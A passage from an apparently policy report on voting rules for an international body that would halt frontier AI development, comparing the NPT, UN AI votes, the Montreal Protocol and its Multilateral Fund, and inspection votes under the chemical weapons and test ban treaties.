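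The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has had similar trouble. Its 190 members normally meet every five years to review how well it is working and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The last three conferences ended without one. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put forward the draft. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the draft declared that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on this language. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

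Viet said that no state had blocked consensus, because he saw that there was none and never asked for it. Other parts of the text had also caused difficulties. A commentary in the European Leadership Network's *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (2026) had already warned of a wider split between nuclear-armed states and their allies, who regard nuclear deterrence as necessary, and many other members, who see it as dangerous and a breach of the promise to disarm. By contrast, Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a single regional issue at each of the three conferences and concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional issues.

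The IAEA Board passed its June and September resolutions on the same dispute by majority vote. The comparison is not exact, since the Board had to judge one country's conduct and the conference was trying to agree on a general document. But many of the same governments sat in both bodies, and they could reach a decision only in the Board, which took votes.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, show how consensus can weaken a text as well as block it. The talks take place under a convention with 128 member states. Before a conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating a set of rules. After 13 years of discussion and a week of talks that ran into overtime, members agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. Some had objected to the word "negotiate",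 the conference president said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Members left open whether the instrument would be binding, although most wanted it to be.

Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel.

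| Forum | What the members failed to agree on | Who mainly objected |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament, since 2009 | Starting talks on material for nuclear weapons | Pakistan |
| NPT conference, 2015 | A final document | United States |
| NPT conference, 2022 | A final document | Russia |
| NPT conference, 2026 | A final document | United States and Iran |
| Autonomous weapons talks, 2026 | Negotiating binding rules | United States, Russia and Israel |

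None of these objectors is a weak state. Israel is the only one with fewer than 50 million people, and it is a major arms producer. A small state has the same legal right to object, but it would have little protection from the other members' anger. Consensus is formally the most equal voting rule, but in arms control it has mostly served states that were already powerful.

This record may understate how often small states would use a veto, because few of them have the weapons these talks concern. They have been bolder in climate negotiations, where they have more at stake. At Copenhagen in 2009, Tuvalu, Bolivia, Sudan and a few others kept the conference from adopting a deal the largest emitters had made among themselves. A year later in Cancún, Bolivia alone objected to the next agreement, and the chair declared consensus anyway. Under a halt, a small country that hosted a large data centre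 would have much to lose from an inspection and might well object.

One advantage of consensus is that the states whose compliance matters most stay in the negotiations. The treaty banning nuclear weapons is strongly worded but has no nuclear-armed member, whereas the talks on autonomous weapons have produced a weak text that Russia and the United States accepted. Forethought's review associates unanimity with high compliance for much the same reason. In an institution that halts AI development, though, consensus would suit only decisions to loosen or end the halt, because a failure to agree would leave the limits in place.

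### AI at the United Nations

AI has quickly become a major subject at the UN. In the Assembly's general debate of September 2026, 128 delegations raised it, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). In August 2025, the Assembly created the UN's first two permanent bodies on AI, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It did so by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Neither body can make rules. The panel assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits in an annual report, and governments discuss policy in the Dialogue.

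The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

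The United States, a leading state, therefore lost a vote about AI by a wide margin, and the panel began work without its approval. But the panel can only publish reports, so the United States can ignore it without consequence.

A second vote, in November 2026, went quite differently. In an Assembly committee, Russia introduced a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of AI for development and excluding military uses. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Opponents included the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Norway, and the European Union also objected. Several complained about procedure more than content. Mexico voted in favour, and Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in setting the rules.

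The outcome of both votes depends on the rule one applies to them.

| Rule | Panel appointment (117–2–2) | November draft (79–57–47) |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast (the actual rule) | Passes | Passes |
| Two thirds of the votes cast | Passes | Fails, 12 votes short |
| More than half of all 193 members | Passes | Fails, 18 votes short |
| Two thirds of all 193 members | Fails, 12 votes short | Fails, 50 votes short |
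| Consensus | Fails | Fails |

The fourth row shows a panel that only two states opposed. It would have failed if the Assembly had required two thirds of its whole membership, because 72 members did not record a vote. Many delegations are small and miss votes for ordinary reasons. If a halt treaty counted absent members in the total, a leading state could block a decision just by persuading others to stay away.

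The November vote also shows that non-leading states do not form a single group. If every state had an equal vote, a majority of developing countries could outvote the rich allies of the United States. Some of these allies control chip supplies, which would give them a great deal of influence outside the institution even if they had little inside it, and they might refuse to carry out a decision they had opposed.

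UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since asked for something more ambitious. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this would mean common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he wanted to build on the Dialogue, which gives every country a voice, and the panel, which gives all countries the same evidence.

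Guterres leaves office at the end of the year, so his successor will inherit the deadline. The American government has been taking a different approach. In September, President Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

The Barbados summit also gave some idea of how a majority of states might use equal votes. Participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. They also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. These aims are compatible with a halt if the chips run permitted systems and inspectors can count them. But a majority that wanted more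 computing power at home might be slow to vote for a lower cap.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed another body that could make such decisions, a World AI Cooperation Organization, perhaps with headquarters in Shanghai. Its voting rules would matter to non-leading states. With equal votes and majority rule they could outvote China, whereas consensus would give China a veto over every decision. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, describes Beijing as exploiting a real gap. A UN advisory body had found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven major initiatives on AI governance.

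### Do states deserve equal votes?

Supporters of equal votes usually give two reasons. The first is sovereign equality, the principle in the UN Charter that all states have the same legal standing. They argue that if a treaty binds Kenya as firmly as the United States, Kenya should have an equal say in what it requires. The second is risk. Guterres said in Barbados that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

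Of these two reasons, only sovereign equality supports one vote per state, while exposure to risk would justify votes by population. A more practical argument comes closer to supporting equal votes. A country of two million people could host a secret data centre about as well as one of fifty million, so a halt needs the cooperation of both, and a government is more likely to cooperate with a body in which it has a full vote.

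Equal votes are also simple. They avoid the disputes over measurement that have troubled the IMF and the IAEA, and no state can gain votes by building data centres.

Critics object that equal votes ignore population. One remedy is to add a population test, as the Council of the European Union does for many of its decisions. Forethought gives the Council's usual requirement as 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population. Worldwide, that rule would require 107 of 193 states with 65% of the world's population, so the smallest states could no longer take a decision by themselves. But India and China have just over 35% of the world's people, so together they could block any decision. The United States, with 4%, would still need a lot of support from other states to block one.

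States that pay more also get no extra votes. The United States and China together pay about 42% of the UN's regular budget but have one vote each on how to spend it. In 1985 the US Congress voted to reduce American contributions unless votes on the budget were weighted by payment. The Assembly kept equal votes but agreed the next year to seek the broadest possible agreement on budgets, and it has usually settled them by consensus since then. This satisfied the United States for a time because it gave the largest payer something close to a veto. A halt institution with equal votes might be pushed into a similar bargain, keeping majority voting in its rules but deciding money matters by consensus. It could reduce that pressure by keeping its budget small and spreading the cost more widely.

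A vote is also less useful to a government that cannot afford to use it. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured money for the poorest countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. Under the Charter, members that fall two years behind on their contributions can lose their Assembly votes. A halt treaty could pay for small delegations and exempt the poorest members from this penalty. It would also need to give them technical advice, since few of them could judge whether a training run had broken the limit. A panel like the UN's could do some of this work, though it would have to advise them much more often than once a year.

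Vote buying is harder to prevent. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average when it held one of the elected seats on the Security Council, and by more in years when the Council had important business. This suggests that the United States thought those votes were worth paying for, though it doesn't prove that the aid changed any of them. Under a two-thirds rule with equal votes, a leading state facing a penalty would need 64 other states to vote with it to block it, and could start by buying the votes of the poorest. However, only Paraguay voted with the United States on the scientific panel, although Washington may not have tried very hard to win votes over a body that could only write reports.

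Weighted votes would not end vote buying, since a buyer would approach different states. In a small council each vote matters more and would probably cost more, but the buyer would need fewer of them. A secret ballot would help because the buyer could not check how a state had voted. But that state's citizens could not check either, and some states might use the secrecy to protect a violator without defending their choice.

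## The Montreal Protocol: equal weight for donors and recipients

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, divides its members into developed and developing countries. Its most important decisions, if they come to a vote, need a majority of each group. This rule stops developing countries from outvoting the states that pay most of the bills, as they can in the UN General Assembly, and stops the richest states from outvoting almost everyone else, as they can in the IMF.

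The Protocol is also the closest precedent for a halt. In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could thin the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation, and so cause more skin cancers and cataracts. Governments agreed to limit CFCs and later to stop making them, although the trade was profitable. All 193 UN members have since joined. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

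### Tighter limits without new ratification

Members can change the Protocol in two ways. An amendment can bring a new chemical under control, but it binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment tightens the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and it binds every member without further ratification.

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British edition of the original text, sets out the 1987 procedure for adjustments. Members receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before they meet. They must try to reach consensus and may vote only if that fails. The decision normally takes effect six months after members are officially notified of it, even for a state that voted against it.

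Members soon used the procedure to tighten the limits on CFCs. In 1987 they had agreed that developed countries would cut their use of the five main CFCs to 80% of the 1986 level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 lowered the limit to 25% from January 1994 and zero from January 1996, except for uses that members agree are essential. The consolidated *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lists seven meetings that adopted adjustments, the latest in 2018. None of these adjustments had to wait for a legislature's approval, whereas the IMF's quota reforms did.

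A halt institution could use adjustments to lower its cap on computing power. It could also copy a voting rule from the 1987 text, which made the cut to 50% automatic unless two thirds of the members voting, representing two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A halt treaty could likewise schedule a lower cap for each year, so that members who wanted to keep the old cap would have to win a vote to do so.

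The timetable would need to be much shorter, though. Six months' notice and another six before a decision takes effect add up to at least a year, and by then better algorithms could have made the new cap outdated.

Adjustments also apply only to listed chemicals. To control hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but warm the climate, members had to adopt the Kigali Amendment in 2016. By July 2026, 173 of the Protocol's 198 parties (197 states and the European Union) had ratified it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). If a halt treaty capped only the computing power used in training, and developers found a way to get the same capabilities after training, members might wait years for the last holdouts to ratify an amendment. Drafters could reduce this risk by defining the regulated activity broadly, so that a new method would need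 only an adjustment.

### Counting chemicals or counting members

Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the members voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. By rough estimates, developed countries used about 85% of the world's CFCs at the time, so no adjustment could pass if they all opposed it. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* shows that three years later members kept the two-thirds requirement but replaced the consumption test with a double majority.

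| | 1987 rule | 1990 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Members in favour | Two thirds of those voting | Two thirds of those voting |
| Additional test | They account for at least half of all consumption | They include a majority of developing and a majority of developed countries |
| Effect of using more of the chemicals | More weight | None |
| Effect of phasing the chemicals out | Less weight | None |

The last row shows why the old rule could not have worked for long. Developed countries had to phase out CFCs first, and each cut would have reduced their share of consumption and therefore their voting weight. By the late 1990s developing countries would have accounted for most of the remaining consumption and could have met both tests by themselves. The change therefore protected the developed countries that gave up consumption-based weighting, as well as the developing countries it was meant to attract.

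Votes based on computing power would have the same defect unless they used the fixed cut-off date suggested earlier. Counting members by group avoids this defect.

The protocol now has 148 developing and 49 developed members, so if all of them voted, an adjustment would need 132 votes in favour. The developing countries could reach that number on their own, and only the double majority stops them from setting limits for everybody. Any 25 developed states can block an adjustment, while developing countries would need 66 votes to do so. The United States has one vote and no veto, but the European Union's 27 members are a majority of the developed group and can veto an adjustment if they vote together. Nobody seems to have designed the rule to give them this power, but it shows how much a state's influence can depend on who else is in its group.

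### What brought in China and India

China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty let developing countries delay their cuts for ten years as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year. The two countries had about two billion people, so even as members they could have used some 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986. Outside the treaty they had no limit. They used few CFCs at the time, but a billion new refrigerators could have undone the cuts made elsewhere.

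Their objection was mainly about cost. Industrial countries had done most of the damage with cheap chemicals, and a handful of their companies were developing the more expensive replacements. At a conference of 124 nations in London in 1989, China and India asked industrial countries to set up a fund to pay for the switch, and indicated that signing would be difficult until it existed. (This comes from a news report that Sikh Heritage Education reposted without naming its origin.)

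The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and planned a similar ban on products containing them, which could have shut Chinese refrigerator makers out of the market in every member state.

At another meeting in London in June 1990, the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying with the treaty. Developed countries finance it according to the scale the UN uses to share its own costs. They also promised to transfer technology on fair and favourable terms. Decisions about the Fund require the same double majority as adjustments.

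The London text also acknowledges that developing countries' compliance will depend on receiving the money and technology. A country that cannot meet its limits because the help has not arrived can notify the Secretariat, and members may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the matter at their next meeting.

Other countries responded quickly. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that 17 joined in the year after London. According to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, China announced at that meeting, in June 1991, that it would join, and members raised the interim fund to $200 million. India joined in 1992.

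It is hard to separate the effects of the votes and the money, because recipients were offered both at once in London, while the trade bans were taking effect. The Indian government's statements to parliament in August 1990 hint that the money mattered. Ministers stressed to the upper house that joining would cost the government nothing and that the international fund would cover the cost of switching (Rajya Sabha 1990). *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) notes that the treaty's success can be attributed to negotiations that produced the fund and guidelines for technology transfer. Equal votes probably mattered most as a guarantee that donors would not rewrite the terms of payment after a government had converted its factories and could not easily go back.

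### Seven seats for each side

An Executive Committee of 14, with seven members from each group, runs the Fund under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*. Each group chooses its own members, and the chair alternates between the groups every year. The committee approves large projects, decides which costs are eligible and normally meets three times a year. The Fund pays the travel costs of delegates from developing countries, which would have addressed part of Zambia's complaint about the UN's AI meetings.

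The committee must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two thirds of the members voting, including a majority of each group. If all 14 vote, that means ten votes, with at least four from each group. Any four members of one group can therefore block a decision, as can any five members overall.

The double majority adds little here. Seven votes are half of 14, so the two-thirds requirement would already stop either side from winning alone. Of the 16,384 possible coalitions, 1,471 have at least ten votes, and the double majority rules out only the 70 in which all seven members of one group are joined by just three from the other. The equal division of seats provides nearly all the protection on a small council, but in the full meeting, where developing countries outnumber developed ones three to one, that protection comes from the double majority.

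A 1999 article, *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, called equal voting power for developing countries "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". In practice, the committee has worked by consensus. The full meeting had never held a vote as of July 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The voting rule may still influence the bargaining, as it did in Intelsat, because everyone knows that a single holdout could be outvoted.

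Members of the Montreal Protocol have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so no outvoted state has ever had to obey one. This makes the Protocol a weaker precedent for an AI halt than it first appears. A leading state outvoted on a lower cap might well refuse to comply, and nothing in the Protocol's history shows what would happen then.

### How much the donors pay

Donors pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund between 1991 and 2025, and the Fund disbursed $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. It has approved projects in 144 countries, including factory conversions and training for customs officers. The Fund credits these projects with eliminating 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. On those figures, the projects cost less than $9 per kilogram. The pledges average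 about $150 million a year, which is less than the cost of one large AI data centre.

The Fund is describing its own achievements, and some of the reduction would have happened anyway as the new chemicals became cheaper. But developing countries have completely phased out CFCs, and they accepted faster cuts more than once. In 2007 they agreed to bring forward by ten years their phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an early replacement for CFCs. In return, donors promised stable and sufficient funding. So developing countries with half the votes were willing to tighten their own limits, at least when others covered the cost.

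Equal votes have not given recipients control over the amount of funding. Every three years an expert panel estimates what compliance will cost, and members then negotiate the budget. For 2027 to 2029 the panel estimated between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026, after talks in Kigali, members settled on $695 million, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier budgets.

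Donors had some grounds for resisting. At the July meeting, Australia and the United States argued that the previous budget, just under $1 billion, had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained about the large unspent balance. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the budget to match the panel's estimate. Since a budget needs a majority of donors, recipients could not have voted themselves more. A failure to agree would also have left the Fund without new contributions, so delay was more dangerous for recipients than for donors.

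Some donors also pay late. Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reported in 1992 that France, the United Kingdom, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their contributions for the previous two years and unwilling to pledge more. Lawyers have since debated whether a country that fails to pay is in breach of the Protocol. Non-leading states would want a halt treaty to settle this in advance, for example by suspending a donor's vote on loosening the halt if the donor stopped paying.

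### Four variants, and a deadlock

Several later funds adopted a balance between donors and recipients, each with its own rule. The Global Environment Facility pays for environmental projects under several treaties, the Global Fund fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the Green Climate Fund helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), part of the World Bank Group, insures foreign investors against political risks.

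| Body | How it balances the two sides | What a vote takes | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Environment Facility | 16 of 32 council seats go to developing countries | 60% of member countries and 60% of contributions | More than 40% of members, or donors of more than 40% of the money |
| Global Fund | 10 votes for donors, 10 for recipients and civil society | Two thirds of each group | 4 votes in either group |
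| Green Climate Fund | 12 seats for each side | Four fifths of those voting, with fewer than 4 against on either side | 4 members of one side, or any 5 |
| MIGA | Extra "parity votes" bring each side to half the total | Simple majority for most decisions | Half of the votes |

The Global Environment Facility's rule is the most favourable to large donors, because requiring 60% of contributions works much like the old consumption test. A few of the biggest donors can block a decision, whereas in the Montreal committee Belgium's vote counts as much as America's. EIA (2025), a campaign group, points out that the Facility is also more independent of the treaties it serves, which give it only broad guidance, while the Protocol's members decide the Multilateral Fund's priorities directly. A halt institution that left payments to an outside fund could have trouble keeping its promises to non-leading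 states.

At MIGA, equal vote totals protect developing countries less than they seem to. If developed countries hold exactly half the votes, they can win an ordinary decision with the support of one developing country, however small. A double majority would require them to persuade most developing countries. MIGA has stricter rules for amendments and some other matters, which according to Forethought require two thirds of the votes and 55% of the shares.

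The Green Climate Fund is the clearest example of deadlock between equal sides. In its first years, its board had 12 members from each side and could decide only by consensus. At a meeting in South Korea in July 2018, members spent much of their time arguing about the agenda. The disputes were mostly between donors and recipients, who disagreed about how to raise new money and on what conditions, after the United States had stopped paying its pledge. The board approved none of the 11 projects before it, worth nearly $1 billion, and the fund's executive director resigned.

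The breakdown was temporary. Three months later the board approved 19 projects, and in 2019 it adopted the voting rule in the table as part of the repair. Equal numbers let either side hold out, but the consensus requirement let any single member do the same. A three-month delay is tolerable for a climate project but too long for an urgent inspection.

The Montreal Protocol has had a deadlock too, though not between donors and recipients. In November 2025 members could not agree on which Eastern European state should join the ten-member Implementation Committee, which examines possible breaches. The committee could not meet without its full membership, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026), so the dispute over one seat stopped its work for eight months, even though the members could have voted. They had to hold an extraordinary meeting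 in July, where they approved the missing members by acclamation and so avoided a first vote. A halt treaty could let the previous members stay on until their successors take office.

### What a halt could pay

Substitutes for CFCs were on the way when governments negotiated the Protocol, and people could keep their food cold with another chemical. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* describes the treaty as by most accounts an unqualified success, but also, in its subtitle, as "remarkably particular". A halt would lack one of those particulars, the availability of substitutes. Nothing else would do everything that superintelligent AI might do, so the Fund's principle of paying the extra cost of an alternative cannot be applied directly. Nobody could calculate how much a country lost by forgoing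 benefits such as cures for diseases from a system that was never built.

Some costs of compliance would be measurable, such as registering chips, training inspectors and customs officers, and keeping records of who rents computing power. The Multilateral Fund pays for very similar things, and a halt fund could cover these costs for every poor country at little expense. This would make compliance possible, but it would do little to persuade a government that felt it was giving up its future prosperity.

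Access to existing AI would be worth more. A halt would make that access more valuable than it is today, because the strongest permitted model would not be outdated within a year. The leading states could promise every member the same models at cost, for medicine, schools and public administration. Non-leading states would have reason to distrust a service that ran only in American or Chinese data centres, especially after the American export-control directive on Anthropic's models. Hosting copies in several regions under the institution's control would be a stronger guarantee, but it would also create more places where someone could steal or modify a model.

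Judging by the requests at the Barbados summit, computing power would be the most popular form of aid, but also the most awkward, because a fund that handed out chips would spread the equipment needed to breach the halt. The Multilateral Fund, by contrast, paid countries to use less of what the Montreal Protocol controlled. Supplying chips that can run models but are poorly suited to training them would reduce the danger, as would placing shared data centres under permanent inspection.

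The ozone treaty also shows that substitutes can cause new problems. HFCs replaced earlier chemicals but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so members later had to negotiate limits on them too. HFC production and consumption peaked only in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Similarly, an AI system that looked safe enough to give away at the start of a halt might look less safe after people had spent ten years finding better ways to use it. The institution would need the power to withdraw or replace such a system without appearing to break its side of the bargain.

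The Protocol's grace period would also be hard to copy. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, which was acceptable because a few more years of their CFC emissions did limited harm. A single forbidden training run could be catastrophic, so no state could have a grace period. But most non-leading states are far below any likely cap and could keep developing AI for years before reaching it, which would give them some of the same benefit.

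Suspending penalties for countries that had not received their money would be equally risky. If a leading state failed to deliver the promised models, its partners could not respond by letting laboratories train new ones. They would need a different remedy, such as a claim on money donors had paid in advance.

The Protocol relies mostly on governments' own reports and has no inspectors like the IAEA's. Atmospheric measurements show higher emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than governments report. In response, members encouraged voluntary data sharing and asked for more analysis in November 2026, but failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. Equal weight for donors and recipients has worked well for setting limits and spending money, but it has not been tried on anything like a forced inspection. If ordering an inspection required a majority of both groups,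 a suspected state could block it by winning over only half of its own group.

### Who would be a donor?

The Protocol grouped countries partly by their consumption. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year received the longer deadline and a claim on the Fund. Countries could qualify until 1999, and few have changed groups since. The Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* lists Kuwait with the developing countries on the current committee and Kazakhstan with the developed ones, although Kuwait's income per person is more than twice Kazakhstan's. China also belongs to the developing group and has been the Fund's largest recipient.

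China's position would be much harder to settle in a halt. China is clearly a leading state by total computing power, but the United States has about 20 times as much per person, according to figures from Pilz and colleagues. A per-person threshold like the ozone treaty's could therefore place China among the recipients. The United States would be unlikely to pay into a fund on those terms, or to accept its main rival as a leader of the group whose majority it needed. China has long described itself as a developing country and might refuse to be classed as anything else.

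A donor group of only the two leading states would cause a different problem, because each would have a veto over every decision, as in MIRI's council. In a group of ten, a majority would be six votes, so neither leader could block a decision alone. But American allies would probably hold most of the other places, as they would among designated seats on a council. Including rich states without frontier AI, such as Norway or Saudi Arabia, would make the group more varied and bring in money.

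Supply-chain states fit neither group well. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would lose sales of chips and equipment under a halt, so they could ask for compensation, but they are also rich enough to pay. If they sat with the donors, a majority of recipients could not pass anything without the support of some of them, which would reflect their importance. If they sat with the recipients, they would hold three of nearly 190 votes. The International Seabed Authority handles such mixed interests by dividing its council into more than two groups.

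Part of the difficulty comes from using one classification to set both payments and votes, as IMF quotas do. A halt treaty could set contributions by national income, as the UN does, and group states for voting by what each would have to give up. China could then pay according to the size of its economy without accepting that it was a developed country. Non-leading states could also hold half the votes without all of them being entitled to funding, which the poorest need far more than Kuwait does.

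## The chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties: votes on inspections

Members of the Montreal Protocol have never had to force an inspection on one another, but two arms control treaties from the 1990s have rules for doing so. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions but is not yet in force. Under both treaties, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice inspection, which an executive council can prevent. The two councils have similar memberships, and each member has one vote, but the chemical weapons council votes on whether to stop an inspection, while the test ban council votes on whether to allow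 one.

### The same votes, opposite results

*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets the chemical treaty's rules for these visits, known as challenge inspections. The accuser sends its request to the Director-General, who checks that it is complete and starts preparing at once. The council then has 12 hours to cancel the inspection as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Cancelling requires the votes of three quarters of all council members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, a reversed vote like the one that restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025.

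Under the test ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour, and the council must decide within 96 hours, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), which reprints the text and recounts the negotiations. The accuser and the accused again have no vote.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | 41 | 51 |
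| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to approve it |
| If nobody votes | It goes ahead | It does not |
| An abstention helps | The accuser | The accused |
| Smallest group that can decide the matter by not voting | 11 members can let it go ahead | 22 members can block it |

The last row assumes that neither the accuser nor the accused sits on the council. If both do, the numbers fall to 9 and 20.

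The two treaties' voting rules can give opposite results from the same votes. In June 2025, the IAEA Board adopted a finding against Iran by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Suppose its members had voted the same way on whether to inspect a site. Scaled to the Board's 35 members, the test ban treaty's rule would require 21 votes in favour, so the inspection would fail by two votes. The chemical weapons treaty's rule would require 27 votes against to block the inspection, 24 more than were cast, so it would go ahead. In a council of 51 with no abstentions, the two rules would give opposite results whenever 13 to 29 members favoured the inspection.

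Abstentions account for much of the difference. A government that fears both the accuser and the accused will often prefer to abstain, which helps block an inspection under the test ban treaty but helps it go ahead under the chemical weapons treaty. To stop a challenge inspection of a friendly state, a government must openly vote against it and persuade 30 others to do so within half a day.

The test ban treaty also has a reversed vote, but only after an inspection has begun. Inspectors report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless 26 members vote to end it. This makes it easier to keep an inspection from starting than to stop one under way. Drilling, however, requires 26 votes in favour.

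If a halt institution used the chemical weapons treaty's rule on inspections, Brazil could obtain an inspection of a data centre in Texas as long as about a quarter of the council did not vote against it. Under MIRI's draft, the United States could refuse the inspection on its own.

### Who sits on the two councils

Both treaties divide council seats among regions and reserve some for technically important states, much as the IAEA does with its designated seats, but each region chooses its own candidates. The conference of all members then elects them for about two years. The chemical treaty's *Article VIII The Organization* reserves 16 of the 41 seats for the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. The test ban treaty reserves at least a third of each region's seats, or at least 20 of the 51 overall, for states with relevant nuclear capabilities, taking into account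 their monitoring stations, expertise or budget contributions.

| Region | Chemical council (reserved seats) | Test ban council (reserved seats) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 (3) | 10 (4) |
| Asia and the Pacific | 9 (4) | 15 (6), in two regions |
| Eastern Europe | 5 (1) | 7 (3) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 (3) | 9 (3) |
| Western Europe, North America and others | 10 (5) | 10 (4) |
| Alternating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | none |
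| Total | 41 (16) | 51 (20) |

Spreading the reserved seats across regions prevents rich allies from taking most of them. But the Western group still has almost enough members to guarantee a challenge inspection. If none of its ten members voted to stop one, the other 31 could stop it only if they all voted to do so and the accused state was not among them.

The test ban treaty also reserves one seat in each region for the state that has waited longest to serve, so states that their neighbours might never choose can still serve. Ties are settled by English alphabetical order. An annex assigns every state to a region, because a state without one can be shut out. Kazakhstan was kept off the IAEA Board for three decades that way. To assign every state, the negotiators had to override Middle Eastern delegations that did not want Israel in their group.

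The chemical treaty reserves seats for the states with the largest chemical industries in each region, but does not guarantee them membership. Regions have to choose these states only "as a rule", and in 2023 the conference did not re-elect Russia, which has the largest chemical industry in Eastern Europe. A halt institution could use the same system to include the leading AI states of Africa and Latin America, but the United States and China would probably want firmer wording for their own seats.

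### How the test ban council came to need 30 votes

The inspection rule was the last issue that the test ban negotiators settled. The United States wanted the treaty's technical staff to be able to send a team to any suspicious event unless a majority of the council voted to stop it. Diplomats called this a "red light" process. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel wanted a "green light" process, in which each inspection would need approval by two thirds or three quarters of the council, because they feared that rivals would use inspections to harass them or to spy on military sites. The United States replied that politicking over the vote would give a violator time to destroy evidence.

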